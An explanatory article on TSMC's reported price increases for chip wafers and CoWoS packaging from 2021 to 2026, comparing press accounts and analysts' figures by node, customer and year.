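# TSMC's price increases for wafers and CoWoS packaging, 2021–2026

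## How TSMC sets its prices, and the increase of 2021

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Its customers include Nvidia, AMD and Apple. TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI accelerators, the chip packages used to train and run AI models, and assembles many of them with its CoWoS packaging method. It has raised its prices repeatedly since 2021. TSMC publishes no price list, so most reported figures come from customers and suppliers who spoke anonymously to outlets such as Nikkei Asia, Commercial Times and DigiTimes.

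The first broad increase came in August 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, when TSMC reportedly told customers that it would charge up to 20% more. Press accounts disagree about the size of the increase and its starting date. TSMC's later financial results allow a rough check on these accounts.

### What a customer buys

A foundry charges by the wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across that holds many copies of a design. Each copy is called a die. Some dies fail, and the share that work is the yield. A designer's silicon cost per working die is the wafer price divided by the number of working dies on the wafer. If the yield stays the same, a 10% rise in the wafer price raises that cost by 10%.

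The price of a wafer depends mainly on its node, the generation of manufacturing process used to make it. TSMC's newest nodes, from oldest to newest, are N5, N4, N3, N2, A16 and A14. In its accounts, TSMC classes nodes of 7 nanometres (nm) and below as advanced. Older nodes are called mature, and most of the chips in a car are still made on them.

An AI accelerator needs a second service, CoWoS, short for Chip on Wafer on Substrate. TSMC takes one or more finished processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and bonds them side by side onto an interposer, a layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. At this point the interposer is still part of an uncut wafer. According to WikiChip, TSMC then thins the wafer until the vertical connections through the silicon show on the underside, adds solder bumps there, cuts the wafer into units and bonds each unit to a package substrate.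 Encapsulation, testing and cooling parts come last, according to SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) Wiki*. The version with a solid silicon interposer reaches about 2,700 square millimetres. For anything larger, TSMC recommends two other versions on its *CoWoS®* page, one with polymer-and-copper wiring and one with small silicon bridges inside a moulded layer.

CoWoS has its own price because it is a separate process, which TSMC carries out in dedicated "backend" plants for assembly and testing. Packaging can therefore run short when wafers do not, or the reverse. Some parts also come from other companies. Memory makers supply the HBM, and another manufacturer can supply the silicon interposer, which is often made on the old 65 nm process, according to AnandTech's *3DFabric*. In its 2022 annual report, TSMC counted packaging under "Others" rather than wafer revenue, together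 with testing, mask making, design services and royalties. That line came to about NT$272 billion, or 12% of revenue. The 2021 increases applied to wafers, and TSMC dates the surge in demand for CoWoS to 2023.

### How TSMC and its customers agree on a price

TSMC negotiates prices with each customer separately. A person told the Wall Street Journal, for a story of 26 August 2021 reposted by the brokerage platform Moomoo, that these talks usually take place in August or September for deliveries in the following year. Firm orders come later. According to TSMC's *20F 2019*, its annual filing for US investors, customers rarely order far in advance but discuss their expected needs first, and some pay deposits to reserve capacity. Before the shortage those deposits were small, about $50 million at the end of 2019.

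The quoted price was also rarely final. The largest customers received a volume discount of around 3%. TSMC usually lowered a product's price each quarter once production was running smoothly, according to sources cited in Nikkei Asia's *TSMC cancels chip price cuts and promises USD 100 billion investment surge*. A price freeze therefore amounts to an increase for customers who had been counting on a cut.

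TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, so it has no single price for newspapers to report. A chip designer that buys only 28 nm wafers knows little beyond its own quote. Sources may also date the same increase differently, one from when new orders cost more and another from the first delivery at the higher price. TSMC does not comment on its quotes, so nobody corrects a wrong figure and other outlets repeat it.

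TSMC's average wafer price rises when it charges more for the same wafer, such as N5, and also when customers move to a more expensive one, such as N3. Only the first is a like-for-like increase, because an N3 wafer is a different and denser product. Suppose a foundry sells 90 wafers at $5,000 and 10 at $15,000, for an average of $6,000. If the split shifts to 80 and 20, the average rises to $7,000, almost 17% more, though neither price has changed. Something like this happened in late 2023. TrendForce (2024) put TSMC's average wafer price at $6,611 in that period, up 22% in a year, and attributed the rise to the arrival of N3.

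### Discounts end, December 2020 to July 2021

TSMC ended its volume discount first. On 16 December 2020, *TSMC Ends Its Volume Discounts For the Biggest Customers* (TechPowerUp, 2020) relayed a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency that TSMC was withdrawing the 3% discount from customers such as Apple, Nvidia and AMD. Taiwan News gave January 2021 as the starting date. TSMC did not announce the change.

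It is less clear whether TSMC also raised its quotes that winter. Nikkei Asia's *TSMC Hikes Chip Prices by up to 20% as Shortage Persists* (2021) reported that TSMC and other Taiwanese chip companies raised prices by more than 10% between autumn 2020 and spring 2021. Commercial Times, as cited in The Block's *Bitmain's chip supplier TSMC to increase wafer prices by up to 20%* (2021), reported that TSMC had kept its quotes unchanged for several years. The second account fits better with Chen and Shen's *TSMC to raise quotes for advanced, mature process technologies by 10-20%*, a DigiTimes story from August 2021. It attributed several increases since mid-2020 to two smaller Taiwanese foundries, United Microelectronics (UMC) and Powerchip, but listed only cancelled discounts for TSMC. The increase of more than 10% that Nikkei Asia reported was therefore probably by TSMC's rivals.

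In March 2021 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told customers in a letter seen by Nikkei Asia that the company would "suspend wafer price reductions starting December 31", for four quarters. Wei called this a "modest action" and tied it to a plan to invest $100 billion over three years. He wrote that TSMC's plants had run at full capacity for twelve months without catching up with demand. In its statement to Nikkei Asia, TSMC confirmed the investment but did not mention prices.

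Wei made the clearest on-the-record statement on 15 July, telling analysts in the *Q2 2021 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021) that "we are firming up our wafer pricing". He gave no percentage, node or date.

### The notice of 25 August

Increases for particular products came next. On 9 August, *Insiders* (2021), a SemiMedia article, reported that TSMC was asking makers of display-driver chips for 15–20% more on new orders, effective immediately, which meant $1,700 to $1,900 a wafer at 80 nm. The same day, *Chip stop signal?* (2021), an article from the metals-market service SMM, cited a Taiwanese trade paper's report that TSMC would hold its 28 nm contract prices for the rest of the year and charge 10–15% more only on some additional orders. By 25 August, Chen and Shen's sources at chip designers expected 28 nm quotes of nearly $3,000 from January 2022.

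On that day, a Wednesday, TSMC notified customers of a general price increase. The Taiwanese paper United Daily News published one version of the details, which Zafar's *TSMC Raises 7nm & 5nm Chip Prices By Up To 10%* and Forkast's *Taiwan Semiconductor chip price increase on the way* relayed in English. Four other outlets had their own sources or drew on different local reports.

| Original outlet | Advanced nodes | Mature nodes | Start |
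|---|---|---|---|
| United Daily News (Zafar; Forkast) | 7–9% at 7 and 5 nm | 20% | Fourth quarter of 2021; at once for some customers |
| Commercial Times (The Block) | 10% at 7 nm | 10–20% at nodes such as 16 nm | First quarter of 2022 |
| DigiTimes (Chen and Shen) | About 10% below 16 nm | Up to 20% at 16 nm and above | 2022, and orders due for fulfilment from December 2021 |
| Wall Street Journal (Moomoo) | About 10% | About 20% | Late 2021 or 2022 |
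| Nikkei Asia | Up to 20%, no split by node | Up to 20%, no split by node | Varies by customer; at once for some |

TSMC confirmed none of these figures. The reports disagree less about size than they appear to, since "about 10%" is a fair rounding of 7–9%, and "up to 20%" covers both a flat 20% and a range of 10–20%. The outlets also drew the line between old and new chips in different places, mostly around 16 nm, well above the 7 nm boundary in TSMC's accounts. SiliconANGLE's *TSMC will reportedly raise prices of advanced chips by 10%* (2021) pointed out that the Journal did not specify which chips fell on which side. Only eeNews Europe's *tsmc to drive global inflation with 20 price rise* expected the steepest increases at 7 nm, which looks like a mistake, given that five other reports put them at older nodes or gave no split.

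The dates are harder to reconcile. Nikkei Asia's September article *Chip prices set to rise into 2022 as TSMC hikes rates* gives 1 October as the official start of the increases, with each customer negotiating its own terms before then. A wafer takes roughly two to three months to process, so an order placed in October at the new price would arrive around the turn of the year. That would explain why some reports date the increases to the fourth quarter and others to early 2022. Immediate increases for some customers would then result from their individual terms, or from extra orders like those for display drivers.

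### Why the older nodes rose most

The shortage was worst in cheap, older chips. Power-management chips, display drivers and most automotive chips depended on 28 nm and similar processes. Executives and distributors told Nikkei Asia that the price of some microcontrollers, the small control chips found in almost every device, rose from $0.20 to over $1 in less than a year. Dale Gai of the research firm Counterpoint said designers were paying foundries 40% more for the scarcest older chips.

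TSMC had also lost some of its price premium at mature nodes. According to industry insiders, it normally charged around 20% more than its competitors, but by 2021 UMC had raised its prices so often that some of its services cost more than TSMC's. A 20% increase at mature nodes therefore restored part of that premium. At 7 and 5 nm, TSMC had few competitors' prices to catch up with, and customers were already paying a premium.

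TSMC attributed the increase to rising costs. On the July call, Wei cited more complex leading-edge processes, new investment in mature nodes, factories outside Taiwan and more expensive materials. The chairman, Mark Liu, said the overseas plants could not at first match Taiwanese costs, and that TSMC was working with customers to reflect this in wafer prices. The mature-node investment included new 28 nm production in Nanjing, with a target of 40,000 wafers a month by mid-2023.

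Sources close to the company gave Nikkei Asia a more tactical reason. Customers were double-booking, ordering more chips than they needed to secure a place in the queue, and TSMC could no longer tell what real demand was. A higher price makes surplus orders more expensive. K.S. Pua, the head of Phison, which designs memory-controller chips and buys from both TSMC and UMC, welcomed the increase for this reason. Another chip executive described "great shock" and a scramble to renegotiate contracts, and said they had not seen such a broad increase from TSMC in over a decade.

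Andrew Lu, an analyst at Sinolink Securities, told the Wall Street Journal that TSMC had put too much of its capital budget into the most advanced chips and lost market share in older ones, and that the increase was "making up for misallocating their capital spending". There is some support for his view, since prices rose most where TSMC had invested least and supply was tightest. But rivals that specialised in mature nodes were also short of capacity, and had raised prices sooner. Underinvestment at TSMC may have worsened the shortage, but it was probably not the main cause of a price rise across the whole industry.

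Profit was at least one motive for the increases. Analysts at Bernstein expected them to lift TSMC's revenue by 10–15% and its earnings by 20–30%. Earnings rise faster than revenue because a higher price doesn't add to the cost of making a wafer. TSMC's operating margin was 39.1% in the second quarter of 2021, so a 10% price rise with costs unchanged would have raised operating profit by about 26%, and a 15% rise by about 38%. Bernstein's earnings range is lower at both ends, which is consistent with the rising costs that Wei described.

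### How much of the increase took effect

In October, TSMC's executives still would not confirm the increase. BusinessLIVE's *TSMC lifts 2021 revenue growth target to 24% amid robust chip demand* (2021) reports that they said only that pricing was "strategic, not opportunistic", a phrase Wei had used in July.

In its annual report for 2022, TSMC listed a higher average selling price first among the causes of that year's growth in revenue and gross profit. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, rose from 51.6% to 59.6%, according to TSMC's *2022 Business Overview*. Wafer revenue grew from NT$1,405 billion on 14.18 million wafers in 2021 to NT$1,992 billion on 15.25 million in 2022, so average revenue per wafer rose 32%, from about NT$99,100 to NT$130,600.

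Only part of this increase can come from higher prices for the same wafers. Advanced nodes brought in half of wafer revenue in 2021, so increases of 10% on that half and 20% on the other would have raised the average by about 15%. The remaining 15% or so has two obvious sources. TSMC bills largely in US dollars, and it reported a favourable exchange rate. It also sold more of its expensive wafers. TSMC reported that advanced nodes as a whole grew only from 50% to 53% of wafer revenue. However, the N5 family reached 26% of revenue in 2022, compared with the roughly 20% that Wei had forecast for 2021.

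The totals are therefore consistent with most of the reported increase having taken effect, but also with a somewhat smaller increase, particularly if the largest customers negotiated concessions. The Wall Street Journal could not determine how much more Apple, one of the largest customers, would pay.

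## Yearly increases and the price of a 2-nanometre wafer, 2022–2025

After the broad increase of 2021, TSMC reportedly raised its prices almost every January. The increases for 2023 to 2026 were smaller, mostly between 3% and 10%, and increasingly concentrated on the advanced nodes and packaging that AI accelerators need. TSMC confirmed none of the percentages. From 2024, outlets also published dollar prices for N2, which entered volume production in 2025. They eventually agreed on about $30,000 per wafer but disagreed on how much more that was than the price of an N3 wafer.

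### The increases of 2023 and 2024

On 10 May 2022, TSMC told customers that they would pay 6% more from January 2023, according to a United Daily News story relayed in TechNode's *TSMC to raise chip production price by 6% next year* (2022). TSMC declined to comment, but customers confirmed to United Daily News that they had received the notice. TechPowerUp, citing Nikkei, put the increase at 5–8%, and DigiTimes's *TSMC plans 5-9% price hike starting in 2023* gave a range of 5–9% for both advanced and mature nodes. In 2021, prices for mature nodes had risen about twice as fast as those for advanced nodes.

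Demand for consumer chips then weakened, but DigiTimes reported in September 2022 that TSMC had not revised its plan. In July 2024, the bank Morgan Stanley sent clients a note about TSMC's prices. *TSMC may increase wafer pricing by 10% for 2025*, Shilov's article on the note, put the 2023 increase at 5%, one percentage point less than planned. The difference could be due to rounding or concessions to some customers.

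The evidence for a 2024 increase is weaker. In June 2023 Chen and Shen, in *TSMC planning 3–6% price hike starting in 2024*, reported that TSMC was considering raising prices for advanced nodes by 3–6%, depending partly on the process and the size of the order. An investor news item, GuruFocus' *TSMC (TSM) Plans Aggressive Price Hike for 2025* (2024), treated that increase as having taken effect. But Shilov listed increases only for 2022, 2023 and 2025, and put the total rise for N4 and N5 wafers at about 25% since early 2021. Those three increases, of 10%, 5% and 11%, compound to 28%, which already exceeds that total without an increase in 2024. Some buyers of N4 and N5 wafers therefore probably paid no more in 2024 than in 2023.

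### The increases of 2025 and 2026

In August 2024, sources at chip designers told DigiTimes they expected 5 and 3 nm wafers to cost 3–8% more in 2025. Estimates rose during the autumn, and by late October GuruFocus put the increase at 8–10% for AI and other high-performance chips and about 6% for phone chips.

The most detailed forecasts had come from Morgan Stanley's analysts, who based their July note on conversations in the supply chain. They thought customers such as Nvidia would tolerate an increase of about 10% for 4 nm-class wafers, from around $18,000 to around $20,000. They expected only 4% on N3, where talks with Apple and other consumer-electronics companies had been difficult, and probably no increase on nodes such as 16 nm, where TSMC had enough capacity. Their forecast for the average increase across all wafers was 5%. They also said TSMC was hinting that leading-edge capacity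 might run short for customers who did not "appreciate TSMC's value".

In July, the same bank's analysts forecast that CoWoS prices would rise 20% over two years, or less than 10% a year, according to Shilov. TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Prices May Rise 20%* (2024), citing Commercial Times, reported that by November they expected a rise of 10–20% in 2025 alone, depending on how far TSMC expanded capacity. It added that Nvidia had agreed to higher prices. Another TrendForce item gave an increase of 15–20% from January 2025. The figures are compatible if most of a two-year increase came in the first year, but the analysts may also have raised their forecast as the shortage went on.

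On 31 December, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Raise Advanced Node Prices by 5% to 10%* (2024) cited an Economic Daily News report that TSMC might achieve the 5–10% increase partly by reducing discounts. Well-informed sources could therefore give different percentages for the same increase, depending on whether they counted the smaller discounts.

DigiTimes reported that TSMC would raise wafer prices on advanced nodes by 5–10% in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* relayed the breakdown for N5, N4 and N3: 5% for phone processors, 7% for CPUs and 10% for large AI processors. These figures exclude CoWoS. Later reports were slightly lower. In October 2025, the Taiwanese outlet Investor.com expected single-digit increases on 3 to 7 nm nodes, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025). In November, TrendForce's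 *TSMC Reportedly Flags 3–5% Price Hikes for Sub-5nm in 2026* (2025) cited three Taiwanese outlets that reported an average increase of 3–5% on 2 to 5 nm wafers, the first of four yearly increases. Economic Daily News reported a start date of 1 January 2026 and analysts' estimates of 3–10%, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Raise Sub-3nm Prices 3-10% in 2026* (2025).

An average increase of 3–5% is hard to reconcile with DigiTimes's breakdown. High-performance computing, which includes AI processors and CPUs, made up 57% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and phones made up 30%. Weighted by those shares, DigiTimes's percentages average between 6% and 8%. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, wrote in March that TSMC had raised wafer prices by more than 5%, which is closer to DigiTimes's figures.

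TSMC may have raised N3 prices a second time within the year. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) cites a May 2026 Commercial Times report that TSMC was likely to add up to 15% in the second half. The newspaper's sources attributed the expected increase to AI companies moving to N3, which had mainly served phones. TSMC had expanded N3 capacity from about 130,000 wafers a month to at least 160,000 since the start of the year but still could not meet demand.

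### Why the increases moved to advanced nodes

In 2021 the shortage was in older, cheaper chips. By 2024 it had shifted to AI accelerators, which need large dies made on N4 or N3 and then CoWoS packaging. Wei told analysts in October 2024 that demand for CoWoS far exceeded supply, even though TSMC was more than doubling its capacity that year. A year later, in TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), he described AI-related capacity as "very tight" in both wafer production and packaging. By then, advanced nodes brought in 74% of wafer revenue, up from 53% in 2022.

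TSMC had spare capacity on mature nodes and reportedly used pricing to fill it. For 2025, it offered discounts of around 5% to customers with large orders on mature nodes, according to TrendForce. For 2026, customers who bought wafers on old and new nodes together could get better terms, while those who bought only the newest paid the full increase.

Most reports attribute the increases to rising costs, especially for new plants and for production outside Taiwan. Costs did rise, but an N4 wafer costs TSMC about the same to make whichever chip is on it, so they cannot explain why prices went up by 10% for AI processors and 5% for phone processors on the same nodes. The difference more likely reflects what each group of customers was willing to pay. TSMC was also trying to lower its own costs and asked suppliers for cuts averaging 10–20% in the same round of talks, according to Investor.com.

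The 2026 increase would have brought in roughly $4.5 billion a year towards new construction, equal to about a tenth of TSMC's capital spending in 2025. This assumes an average increase of 7.5% on N5, N4 and N3, which accounted for around half of wafer revenue. Tom's Hardware estimated $9 billion by applying the same percentage to TSMC's entire revenue, then about $120 billion a year.

### Huang and Wei on whether TSMC charged too little

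Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly welcomed higher TSMC prices, which the company's customers rarely do. In early June 2024, soon after Nvidia's market value passed $3 trillion, Wei said he had complained to Huang, whom he called the "three trillion guy", that Nvidia's products were "so expensive". Wei said he was thinking of "showing our values as well". Business Insider's *Nvidia is making a ton of money* (2024) quotes Huang's reply to reporters: "Raising prices, I think, is consistent with the value that they deliver."

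Commercial Times went further, reporting that Huang agreed TSMC's prices were too low and would support increases on both wafers and CoWoS, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Supports C.C. Wei’s Theory* (2024). "Too low" is the newspaper's paraphrase, and the quoted remarks show only that he accepted an increase. By May 2025, after the next increase had taken effect, he was calling TSMC's prices fair, according to Zafar's *TSMC’s US Arizona Plant Could Hike Chip Prices*.

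Nvidia could absorb higher wafer prices more easily than its rivals. Its gross margin was about 78% in the quarter before Huang spoke, against 53% for TSMC and 47% for AMD. Any increase Nvidia did not pass on would lower its margin, but by less than a low-margin rival's, because wafers make up a smaller share of the price of a high-margin product. Sources told Commercial Times that higher wafer prices would reduce the margins of Apple, AMD and Qualcomm but leave Nvidia's unaffected, which overstates the difference. Morgan Stanley's analysts expected other AI chip designers to accept higher prices if Nvidia did.

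TSMC played down the speculation, calling its pricing "strategy-oriented rather than opportunity-oriented", nearly the same phrase it had used in 2021. Wei had been more direct on an earnings call that April. He cited inflation and electricity prices and said, "We expect our customers to share some of the higher cost with us." He confirmed that talks had begun but gave no figures.

### The premium for wafers made in Arizona

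On the same April call, Wei said that customers who wanted their chips made in a particular place would have to share the extra cost. TSMC's first plant in Arizona began volume production on its 4 nm process at the end of 2024. In April 2025, Economic Daily News reported that TSMC was considering charging up to 30% more there, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans 30% Price Hike for 4nm Chip Production* (2025). TSMC declined to comment.

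The best evidence on Arizona prices is a public statement by Lisa Su, chief executive of AMD, a TSMC customer. In July 2025 she said that chips from Arizona would cost "more than 5% but less than 20%" more than similar ones from Taiwan, according to Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Says Chips From TSMC’s US Plant Cost 5% to 20%* (2025). AMD had not yet received its first Arizona chips, so she was presumably going by agreed prices. Tom's Hardware put the premium at roughly 15% and reported that the 2026 increases would apply equally at every site. An AI processor made in Arizona in 2026 would then cost about 27% more than the same processor made in Taiwan in 2025.

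Estimates of TSMC's own extra costs in the United States vary even more widely, partly because they compare different things. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider*, put the difference at less than 10% for two identical plants built at the same time. But the cost per wafer is more than double that at Fab 18 in Tainan, where TSMC has already written off much of the early equipment cost. A premium of 5–20% could therefore cover the higher cost of operating in the United States, but not the added cost of using a new plant rather than an old one. TSMC absorbs some of the rest. In October 2025 it expected its overseas plants to reduce its gross margin by 1–2 percentage points that year.

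### What an N2 wafer costs

Before October 2024, the usual estimate for an N2 wafer was about $25,000. That month Commercial Times reported that the price might exceed $30,000, double that of a 4 or 5 nm wafer, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Reportedly Set to Double in Price* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* compared the $30,000 figure with $18,500 for N3 and about $15,000 for N4 and N5. The N4 price was uncertain, since Morgan Stanley had put a 4 nm wafer at around $18,000 in July, which would make a $30,000 N2 wafer 67% more expensive rather than twice the price.

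In June 2025, Commercial Times repeated the $30,000 price for a 2-nanometre (N2) wafer. *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* (Sims) called this roughly 66% more than the price of an N3 wafer, which implies an N3 price of about $18,000. On 1 October 2025, EE Times' *TSMC Price Hikes End the Era of Cheap Transistors* put N3 at about $20,000 and N2 at over 50% more.

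A week later Investor.com also put N2 at about $30,000, but reported that this was only 10–20% more than N3, because it priced N3 at $25,000–27,000. PhoneArena applied the new percentage to the earlier N3 price of $20,000 and arrived at $22,000–24,000 for N2, a price that appears in neither original report.

The $20,000 figure fits the earlier reports better. Adding a 2025 increase of 4–10% to the late-2024 price of $18,500 for an N3 wafer gives about $19,200–20,400. To reach $25,000–27,000, the price would have had to rise 35–46% in a year, far more than anyone reported. But the higher figure has some support. In *TSMC’s 2nm Customers Can Take A Breather*, Sohail attributed it to a new increase on N3, with N3E at $25,000 and the later N3P at $27,000. Sohail also recalled a report that Qualcomm and MediaTek had paid up to 24% more for their phone chips after moving to N3P. If the wafer price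 rose by as much, a $20,000 wafer would cost $24,800.

The lower figure may also be out of date. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists a rumoured price of $18,000–20,000 for N3 beside its 2022 launch date. Apple reportedly pays less than other customers, so N3 probably sold at a range of prices in 2025, with $20,000 nearer the bottom and $27,000 the top.

The June 2025 report also gave a price of up to $45,000 per wafer for a later node. TechNode said this was for 1.4 nm, which is A14. Tom's Hardware inferred that it was for A16, but the sentence it quotes from the report refers only to "advanced nodes". A16 seems the better guess, since TSMC planned to start making it in late 2026 and A14 only in 2028.

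The two outlets also disagree about the $725 million figure in that report. TechNode described it as the cost of bringing the whole 2 nm process to production, while Tom's Hardware described it as the cost of developing a single 2 nm chip. Tom's Hardware is more likely to be right, because estimates for developing the earlier 3 nm process ran to $4–5 billion. This is another reason to be wary of TechNode's account of the $45,000 figure.

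### Cost per transistor

A newer node fits more transistors on each wafer, so a higher wafer price does not necessarily mean a higher cost per transistor. If yields are equal, the ratio of new to old cost per transistor is the wafer price ratio divided by the transistor density ratio.

TSMC researchers reported in a 2024 paper, listed on TSMC's *Logic* page, that N2 has more than 1.15 times the chip density of the previous 3 nm node. TSMC says N2P, an enhanced version of N2, has 1.15 times the density of N3E. The figure assumes a typical mix of circuits, with 50% logic and 30% on-chip memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year*. Logic alone becomes 1.2 times as dense.

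If transistor density rises by 15%, a 15% increase in the wafer price leaves the cost per transistor unchanged, while a 50% increase raises it by about 30% (1.50 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.30). The table applies the same calculation to each pair of reported prices.

| Account | N3 wafer | N2 wafer | N2 premium | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before October 2024 (Tom's Hardware) | $18,500 | $25,000 | 35% | Up 18% |
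| Commercial Times, October 2024 (Tom's Hardware) | $18,500 | $30,000 | 62% | Up 41% |
| EE Times, October 2025 | $20,000 | $30,000 | 50% | Up 30% |
| Investor.com, October 2025 (TrendForce) | $25,000–27,000 | $30,000 | 11–20% | Down 3% to up 4% |
| PhoneArena's calculation | $20,000 | $22,000–24,000 | 10–20% | Down 4% to up 4% |

EE Times concluded that N2 would be the first major node to raise the cost per transistor. The conclusion follows from EE Times's N3 price, but with Investor.com's prices the cost hardly changes. N2 also would not be ending a long decline in that cost. Sims mentions an analysis in which it has not fallen for over a decade, and TechSpot's *TSMC could charge over $30,000* dates the plateau to the 28 nm node.

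Early buyers of N2 probably paid more per working transistor than the table suggests, because a new node usually starts with lower yields. In May 2026, investors cited by Commercial Times said TSMC was still in the early stages of improving N2's yield. In return, N2 chips run 15% faster or use 30% less power than their 3 nm predecessors, according to TSMC's paper.

If the $45,000 wafer is A16, the cost per transistor would rise more steeply, by at least 36%, because the wafer would cost 50% more and A16 is at most 1.10 times as dense as N2P. Customers would be paying mainly for a new way of delivering power through the back of the chip, which TSMC expects to cut power use by 15–20%. If the price is for A14, whose logic is more than 1.2 times as dense as N2's, the cost per transistor would rise by just under 25% for a chip made entirely of logic.

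## Increases reported in 2026 for wafers and packaging in 2027

Between June and November 2026, several outlets reported that TSMC would raise prices again in 2027, this time on mature nodes as well as advanced ones. Most reported wafer price increases of 3% to 10%. Some AI chip orders would also carry a surcharge, and CoWoS packaging could cost 10–20% more. TSMC has not confirmed any of these figures. It cites rising costs and the value of its services, but its gross margin in 2026 was far above the 2021 level.

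### The reports of June and July

In early June, Wei told TSMC's shareholders that he "would like to" raise prices. Later that month, *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*, an article in the Taipei newsletter Culpium, reported that TSMC had told customers to expect increases at 7 nm and every newer node. Earlier rumours had covered only N3, which brought in 25% of wafer revenue in the first quarter, compared with 75% for all advanced nodes together. Culpium's sources gave conflicting figures for the increases, mostly between 5% and 10%. Some customers were already paying more, and TSMC had told others to include the higher cost in their purchase orders.

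On 13 July, according to TrendForce, Economic Daily News reported that several chip designers had received notices of higher prices on mature nodes from January 2027. The newspaper expected a single-digit increase, with final prices to follow in the fourth quarter. It called the increase the first on mature nodes in more than three years, which fits DigiTimes's account of an increase across all nodes in 2023. Liu Pei-chen of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research said TSMC had tightened the supply of older nodes by moving capacity to advanced ones, according to TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026). The AI boom had also raised demand for power-management chips, which foundries make on mature nodes.

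Nikkei Asia published the most detailed account on 21 July. Reuters reported in *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027* that base prices at advanced nodes would rise by 5–10%, depending on the customer and product, and prices at 12, 16 and 28 nm by up to 10%. Talks had begun in June and ended in July. Economic Daily News had expected final prices only in the fourth quarter, but Seo (2026) reported in *TSMC to Raise Prices for Advanced and Mature Processes* that TSMC had finished talks with its major customers. Smaller designers may have had to wait.

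TSMC neither confirmed nor denied the report, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Declines To Confirm Report of 2027 Price Hikes*. Evertiq's *Reuters* (2026), an article on a Swedish trade site, attributes the same figures to two people who spoke to Reuters. But the Reuters story it links to credits Nikkei Asia, so the Evertiq and Nikkei Asia accounts probably rest on the same sources.

The reports differ on which advanced nodes would cost more. Evertiq refers to nodes below 6 nm and Seo to nodes below 7 nm, while TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* includes 7 nm. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*, noted that Nikkei Asia had not said whether N2 was included. Analysts at the bank Nomura forecast increases of 5–10% for N2, N3 and N5, according to 赵 in *报道：台积电已通知客户，成熟制程2027年1月起涨价、预计涨幅为个位数百分比*.

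Culpium and Nikkei Asia also disagree about timing. Culpium's sources described increases that had already begun, while Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC was waiting until 2027 to give customers time to prepare. Both reports could be right if the customers already paying more were mostly buying N3 wafers, for which Commercial Times had reported a likely second increase in the second half of 2026.

### The surcharge on extra orders

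Nikkei Asia also reported a new surcharge. If a customer orders more high-performance computing chips than it originally committed to, TSMC will add 10–15% to the price of the extra wafers, on top of the base increase. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) adds the maximum base increase (10%) to the maximum surcharge (15%) to get 25%. If TSMC instead applies the surcharge to the already increased price, the maximum total increase is 26.5% (1.10 × 1.15 = 1.265).

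Few customers would pay 25% more per wafer on average, since that would require having committed to no wafers at all. Suppose wafers cost $20,000 each before the increase, and a designer that committed to 100 orders 120. With a 10% base increase, the first 100 would cost $22,000 each. With the 15-point surcharge added, the other 20 would cost $25,000 each. The average would be $22,500, or 12.5% more than before.

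The surcharge could still matter for AI accelerators, because demand for them has repeatedly exceeded forecasts. High-performance computing brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and grew 20% from the previous quarter, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026). The Chinese site MyDrivers suggested that the surcharge might also apply to Apple's next phone processor. That seems unlikely, because TSMC reports smartphones separately from high-performance computing.

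### A lower estimate in September

Two months later DigiTimes gave a lower figure, relayed by 黃 (2026) in *台積電傳2027年再漲一波！晶圓代工最高喊漲6% 蘋果成本壓力升溫*. It reported that wafer prices would rise by 3–6% from January, with larger increases at N2 and N3, and that TSMC would negotiate prices for mature and specialised processes case by case. The new prices apply based on when wafers leave the factory, so a designer that orders in November and receives its wafers in January would pay the 2027 price.

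The ranges overlap, but their midpoints differ meaningfully, at 4.5% and 7.5%. J.P. Morgan analysts were at the higher end, forecasting 8–10% for advanced nodes. Estimates of the 2026 increase had also fallen in late 2025, but IDC's later figure was closer to the higher estimates. A lower figure late in the year is therefore not necessarily more accurate. It may cover more of the smaller increases or leave out the surcharge.

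### CoWoS packaging

On 27 October, Commercial Times reported that TSMC was preparing to raise CoWoS prices by 10–20%, according to IT之家's *曝台积电先进封装拟涨价最高20%，因AI需求急剧攀升、产能持续吃紧* (2026). 东方财富网's *需求旺盛、产能吃紧！台积电据传拟上调先进封装价格 涨幅最高20%* (2026) attributed the plan to other foundries and packaging companies as well as TSMC. Neither article gave a starting date. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* noted that TSMC had not yet confirmed the plan.

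The newspaper's sources said demand for CoWoS had spread from GPUs to CPUs and to processors designed for a single customer. AI chips also take longer to test, which ties up more equipment. Delivery times for new equipment had lengthened from 3–6 months to 6–8 months, so packaging companies could not expand quickly. Some customers had stopped haggling and would order from anyone who could promise a delivery date.

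Analysts cited in the report expected TSMC's CoWoS capacity to pass 130,000 wafers a month in 2026 and reach 200,000 in 2027. The 2026 figure is close to the 125,000 target Zeng gave in March. If TSMC can raise prices while adding about 50% more capacity in a year, it must expect demand to grow at least as fast.

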